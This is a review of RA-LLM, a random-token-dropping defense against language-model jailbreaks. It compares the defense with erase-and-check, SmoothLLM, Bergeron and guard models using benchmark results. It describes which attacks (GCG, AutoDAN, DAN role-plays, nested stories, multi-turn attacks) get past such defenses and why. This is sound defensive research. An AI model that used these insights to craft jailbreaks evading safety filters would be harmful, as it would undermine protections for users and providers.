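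Another test ran TAP and AutoDAN directly against the defended system, so that the search for a jailbreak would receive RA-LLM's replies as feedback. Neither method found a working prompt, so the success rate was 0%. In the main experiments, the same two methods ignored RA-LLM while building their prompts, and between 12.7% and 42.0% of those prompts got through. An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore it and use the ordinary attack, so a proper adaptive attack should never do worse. The 0% therefore shows that the search broke down and is not strong evidence for the defense. The authors' explanation supports this reading, because they note that RA-LLM answers every rejected prompt with the same fixed sentence, so the search gets no information about which failed prompt came closest.

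In the last test, the authors tried to adapt GCG to produce a suffix that would still work with words missing. At each step, they dropped a random 30% of the tokens and optimized what remained. The search made no lasting progress. They suggest that this goal is harder to reach and that random dropping makes it difficult to tell whether a change has helped. They considered optimizing the chance of passing the whole check instead, but each step would have needed about 20 times as much computation.

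An attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is robust. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* with cases where they knew, from brute-force search, that a working adversarial input existed. The best text-optimization methods of the time failed to find it. In their tests on Vicuna in June 2023, those methods made the model produce toxic text at most 8% of the time. The GCG attack came out the following month, and in Jain and colleagues' tests it succeeded on 79% of harmful requests to Vicuna. The tasks differ somewhat, but Vicuna had seemed robust largely because the earlier attacks were weak.

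Defenses for image classifiers have a longer track record. Jain and colleagues report that defenses that process an image before classifying it often stalled the attacker's optimizer, but attackers with full knowledge of the defense got around this by modifying the optimization. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks have defeated more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences. RA-LLM relies on both randomness and steps an optimizer cannot differentiate, and some public rankings of defenses for earlier systems barred methods with either feature because they are so hard to evaluate.

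The difficulty of searching for a successful prompt arguably protects against attackers who depend on optimizers. Jain and colleagues argue that a defense has value if it greatly raises the computing an attack requires. But Rando and colleagues observe that optimizing text is close to random search, and that human experts often write the best jailbreaks. A person who knows how RA-LLM works can try to write a prompt that still makes sense with a third of its words missing. None of the three tests included such an attacker.

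## Independent tests and RA-LLM's place among jailbreak defenses

Other researchers have tested RA-LLM against many more attacks than Cao and colleagues did. They agree that it stops most GCG suffixes, but their results for fluent jailbreaks vary widely. One group also found that it rejects far more harmless requests than Cao and colleagues reported.

### Two similar defenses from autumn 2023

Two similar defenses appeared within a month of RA-LLM. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, which deletes tokens systematically and runs a safety filter on what remains. *SmoothLLM* changes characters in copies of the request and has the chatbot answer them.

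| | RA-LLM | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to each copy | Drops a random 30% of the tokens | Deletes up to a set number of tokens, trying every allowed deletion | Inserts or replaces a random share of the characters |
| Judge | The chatbot, through its refusals | A separate safety filter | A check on the chatbot's replies |
| Voting rule | Rejects if the chatbot refuses the full request or more than 20% of the copies | Rejects if the filter flags the request or any one copy | Goes with the majority of the replies |
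| Result | The reply to the full request, or a refusal | A label, "harmful" or "safe" | A reply to one of the altered copies |

In its simplest form, erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a request one at a time, up to a limit such as 20. If an attacker has added a suffix of 20 tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. A filter that recognizes the original as harmful will therefore catch the attack, whatever the suffix contains. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covers 92% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and the method labeled 97% of safe requests correctly. RA-LLM's theorem covers only one added token at the default settings.

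The guarantee requires many more checks when the adversarial text can be anywhere. For a 40-token request and a limit of 20 adversarial tokens, the suffix version needs 21 checks. It takes about 600 to cover a block inserted at any position, and about 620 billion to cover 20 tokens scattered through the request. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried checking a random sample of the deletions. This is similar to RA-LLM, but with a filter in place of the chatbot. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the shortened texts, but it has no guarantee.

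Erase-and-check can reject a request after a single flag because its filter checks for harm directly, whereas RA-LLM has to allow for confused replies that look like refusals. Kumar and colleagues also trained a second filter on shortened versions of safe requests to teach it to accept them. Even so, the rule can wrongly reject a safe question like "How do I kill a Python process?", which sounds worse without its last two words.

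SmoothLLM's majority vote is much more lenient than RA-LLM's rule. If the model has a 30% chance of refusing each altered copy of a jailbreak, RA-LLM rejects the request about 76% of the time, while a majority vote over 20 copies stops it about 5% of the time. SmoothLLM can also worsen answers to ordinary requests, because the user receives a reply to a garbled version of the request.

### The main independent test

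In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran nine attacks against seven defenses on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They left out erase-and-check because that defense scales poorly. They started with 60 harmful questions, collected the prompts that made each unprotected model comply, and ran those prompts through the defenses.

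Their main measure is the share of these working jailbreaks that a defense lets through. It tends to be higher than an attack success rate, which also counts attempts that would have failed without any defense. To decide which replies were harmful, the researchers labeled about 1,000 by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 78% for matching refusal phrases, the method Cao and colleagues used to score their attacks.

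The table gives the share of working jailbreaks that got past three of the defenses on Vicuna. Bergeron uses a second language model to help the first one recognize dangerous content.

| Attack on Vicuna | RA-LLM | SmoothLLM | Bergeron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.7% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Parameters (plain question, altered generation settings) | 10.0% | 18.5% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (a language model refines the prompt) | 23.4% | 70.9% | 32.6% |
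| TAP | 23.4% | 65.9% | 32.1% |
| 78 handwritten templates | 41.8% | 67.7% | 32.0% |
| GPTFuzz (a program mutates templates) | 53.8% | 77.2% | 41.5% |
| Jailbroken (templates and encodings) | 56.3% | 74.1% | 31.1% |
| AutoDAN | 60.7% | 97.2% | 48.8% |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 86.7% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Average | 40.6% | 65.2% | 29.1% |

RA-LLM did best against GCG and the Parameters attack. Dropping words easily breaks a GCG suffix, and the Parameters attack adds no adversarial text, so a shortened copy is just a harmful question with some words missing. RA-LLM did worst against attacks that use scenarios written in ordinary prose.

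Xu and colleagues also ran 805 harmless inputs through each defense.

| Defense | Jailbreaks let through, average (Vicuna / Llama 2 / GPT-3.5) | Harmless inputs accepted (Vicuna / Llama 2 / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 40.6% / 38.1% / 48.0% | 75.5% / 88.4% / 83.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 65.2% / 33.9% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 93.8% / 94.2% |
| Bergeron | 29.1% / 10.8% / 16.9% | 98.1% / 98.5% / 98.6% |

Bergeron stopped more jailbreaks than RA-LLM and rejected fewer harmless inputs on all three models, though running a second language model adds substantial computation. RA-LLM stopped more jailbreaks than SmoothLLM on two of the models but rejected more harmless inputs on all three.

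The averages are rough because they weight every attack equally. On GPT-3.5, DeepInception supplied only 13 prompts, all of which got past RA-LLM. Without them, RA-LLM's average falls from 48% to 39%. On Llama 2, DeepInception produced no working prompts, but the average counts it as 0%. Leaving it out raises RA-LLM's average from 38% to 43%.

### Why these results are worse than the authors'

The two sets of results agree on GCG, for which Cao and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 10.7% on Vicuna. They are also not far apart on AutoDAN, which had a 42% success rate in Cao and colleagues' appendix. The widest gap is for handwritten jailbreaks, which succeeded 12% of the time in Cao and colleagues' test and 42% in Xu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues' 78 templates are more likely than Cao and colleagues' five to include some that still work when words are missing.

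The harmless inputs also differed. Xu and colleagues apparently used the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that includes writing and editing tasks, instead of the RA-LLM paper's Bing questions. Dropping a few words often leaves a factual question understandable, but it may remove the part of an instruction that says what to do.

The refusal-phrase check then counts confused replies as refusals, a weakness that Xu and colleagues also point out. If all the inputs were alike, the check would only have to count about 17% of Vicuna's replies to the shortened copies as refusals for RA-LLM to reject a quarter of the inputs. The researchers give no acceptance rate for the undefended models, so some of the rejected inputs may be ones the model would have refused anyway.

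The study also appears to contain errors. It swaps the descriptions of RA-LLM and SmoothLLM, attributing word dropping to SmoothLLM and character changes to RA-LLM. RA-LLM's count of accepted inputs on Vicuna, 608 of 805, is identical to the count for a perplexity-based defense, which could be a copying mistake. The scores for answer quality are odd too. On Vicuna, RA-LLM scored 0.75 and SmoothLLM 2.24, although RA-LLM returns the model's normal answer and accepted only 15% fewer inputs. The researchers may have run a version of RA-LLM that differs from Algorithm 1, or mixed up the two methods in the results.

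Even if the two rows were swapped by mistake, RA-LLM would still let through at least a third of the working jailbreaks on average and reject about 6% to 11% of the harmless inputs.

### Later tests

A larger comparison was much more favorable to RA-LLM. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 29 defenses against 19 attacks on Vicuna, using 342 harmful requests. RA-LLM had the lowest average attack success rate across the attacks, at 12.7%. Erase-and-check averaged 20.7% and SmoothLLM 22.7%, compared with 51% for no defense.

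Part of the disagreement with Xu and colleagues comes from how the results are measured. If 51% of attacks work without a defense and 12.7% work with one, about a quarter of the working attacks still succeed, compared with 41% in the earlier test. The attacks and judges also differed. When Chen and colleagues had 19 automated judges score the same GCG attacks on the undefended model, the success rates ranged from 0% to 95%, so the ranking of defenses is more informative than the percentages. But the ranking doesn't account for harmless requests, so a defense that refused everything would have come first.

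RA-LLM's weaknesses in this test are consistent with its assumption that an attack adds fragile text to a question the model would otherwise refuse. Writing requests in cipher, which leaves no plain question to refuse, succeeded 17% of the time with or without RA-LLM. Rewording the question in the past tense, which changes the question itself and adds no fragile text, succeeded 35% of the time with RA-LLM, down from 54% without it. The highest success rate against RA-LLM, 52%, was for an attack that combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search.

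Wang and Jia tested RA-LLM while studying how to explain its decisions. They ran it with 500 copies per request at their stricter settings, a dropping ratio of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1. For each of three attacks, they used 100 prompts that had worked on undefended Vicuna. RA-LLM let through 1% of the GCG prompts, 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 32% of the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which are handwritten role-plays.

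The DAN result is the clearest evidence that jailbreaks written in ordinary prose still work after words are dropped. Even with 40% of the words missing, the model refused no more than 10% of the copies for about a third of the DAN prompts. A stricter threshold would not help much against prompts like these, and it would reject more harmless requests. With 500 copies, chance has little effect on the result, so RA-LLM would then reject nearly every harmless request whose copies the model refuses, say, 15% of the time.

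Dropping longer pieces of text may work better on long prompts. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, Wang and Jia divided prompts from two newer kinds of jailbreak into ten-word segments and dropped 80% of the segments from each copy. The attack success rates fell to 10% and 2%. An ordinary request of one or two sentences has too few segments for this, and Wang and Jia give no figures for harmless requests.

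RA-LLM has even more trouble stopping attacks spread over several messages. In a 2025 test on GPT-4o-mini, it lowered their success rate only from 94% to 68%, using five copies and checking only the final message.

### Guard models

Much of the recent work on defenses uses guard models, which are separate models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. An input guard checks the request before it reaches the chatbot, and an output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. Unlike RA-LLM, a guard model doesn't depend on the chatbot to refuse. An output guard may also catch a disguised request, because the reply can be plainly harmful even when the request isn't.

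Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses separately and in combination, including SmoothLLM but not RA-LLM. They first measured how much each defense lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and kept only the best four of the six methods that modify the input. SmoothLLM was one of the two they dropped. The worst of the four they kept lowered the quality score by 16.3%, so SmoothLLM must have lowered it by at least that much. RA-LLM should avoid most of this loss because it returns the answer to the full request, although its false rejections would lower its score.

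The attackers in this test had 5 to 80 tries per harmful request, depending on the attack, and needed only one success. This is harder on a defense than the tests of RA-LLM, most of which count each prompt separately. If a defense lets through one working jailbreak in ten, and the results are independent, an attacker with 15 such prompts has a 79% chance of getting at least one through.

On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the best combination of input guards cut attack success by 95%, and the best combination of output guards cut it by 88%. The surviving input modifications, which add reminders, examples or protective text to the request, cut it by at most 31%. For systems where security matters most, Luo and Han recommend combining two input guards, three output guards and a reminder to the chatbot to behave responsibly. This combination cut attack success by 97.4%, lowered the quality score by 9.2%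 and added about two seconds per answer. A lighter pair of input guards cut attack success by 86.7% with no measurable delay, whereas RA-LLM adds more than a third to the response time for harmless requests.

The recommended combinations also worked on newer models. The strongest one blocked every attack that had succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini and cut attack success by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also wrongly rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Neither model had rejected any of these prompts without it. RA-LLM would probably wrongly reject some such prompts too, because the words it drops may be the ones that make a prompt harmless.

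Companies build filters into their commercial chatbots. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, the safety mechanisms of the most advanced proprietary models kept attack success close to zero, so the researchers used less advanced models. They add that providers may apply stronger filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Chen and colleagues also found that content moderation blocked some of their attacks on commercial models. These filters don't stop every jailbreak, since Timm and colleagues still found some in July 2026.

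Like most of the figures for RA-LLM, those for guard models come from attacks that were not tailored to the defense. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. In October 2025, researchers tailored attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had shown attack success rates near zero. RA-LLM was not one of the 12, and the only attacks tailored to it so far are the three that its own authors tried.
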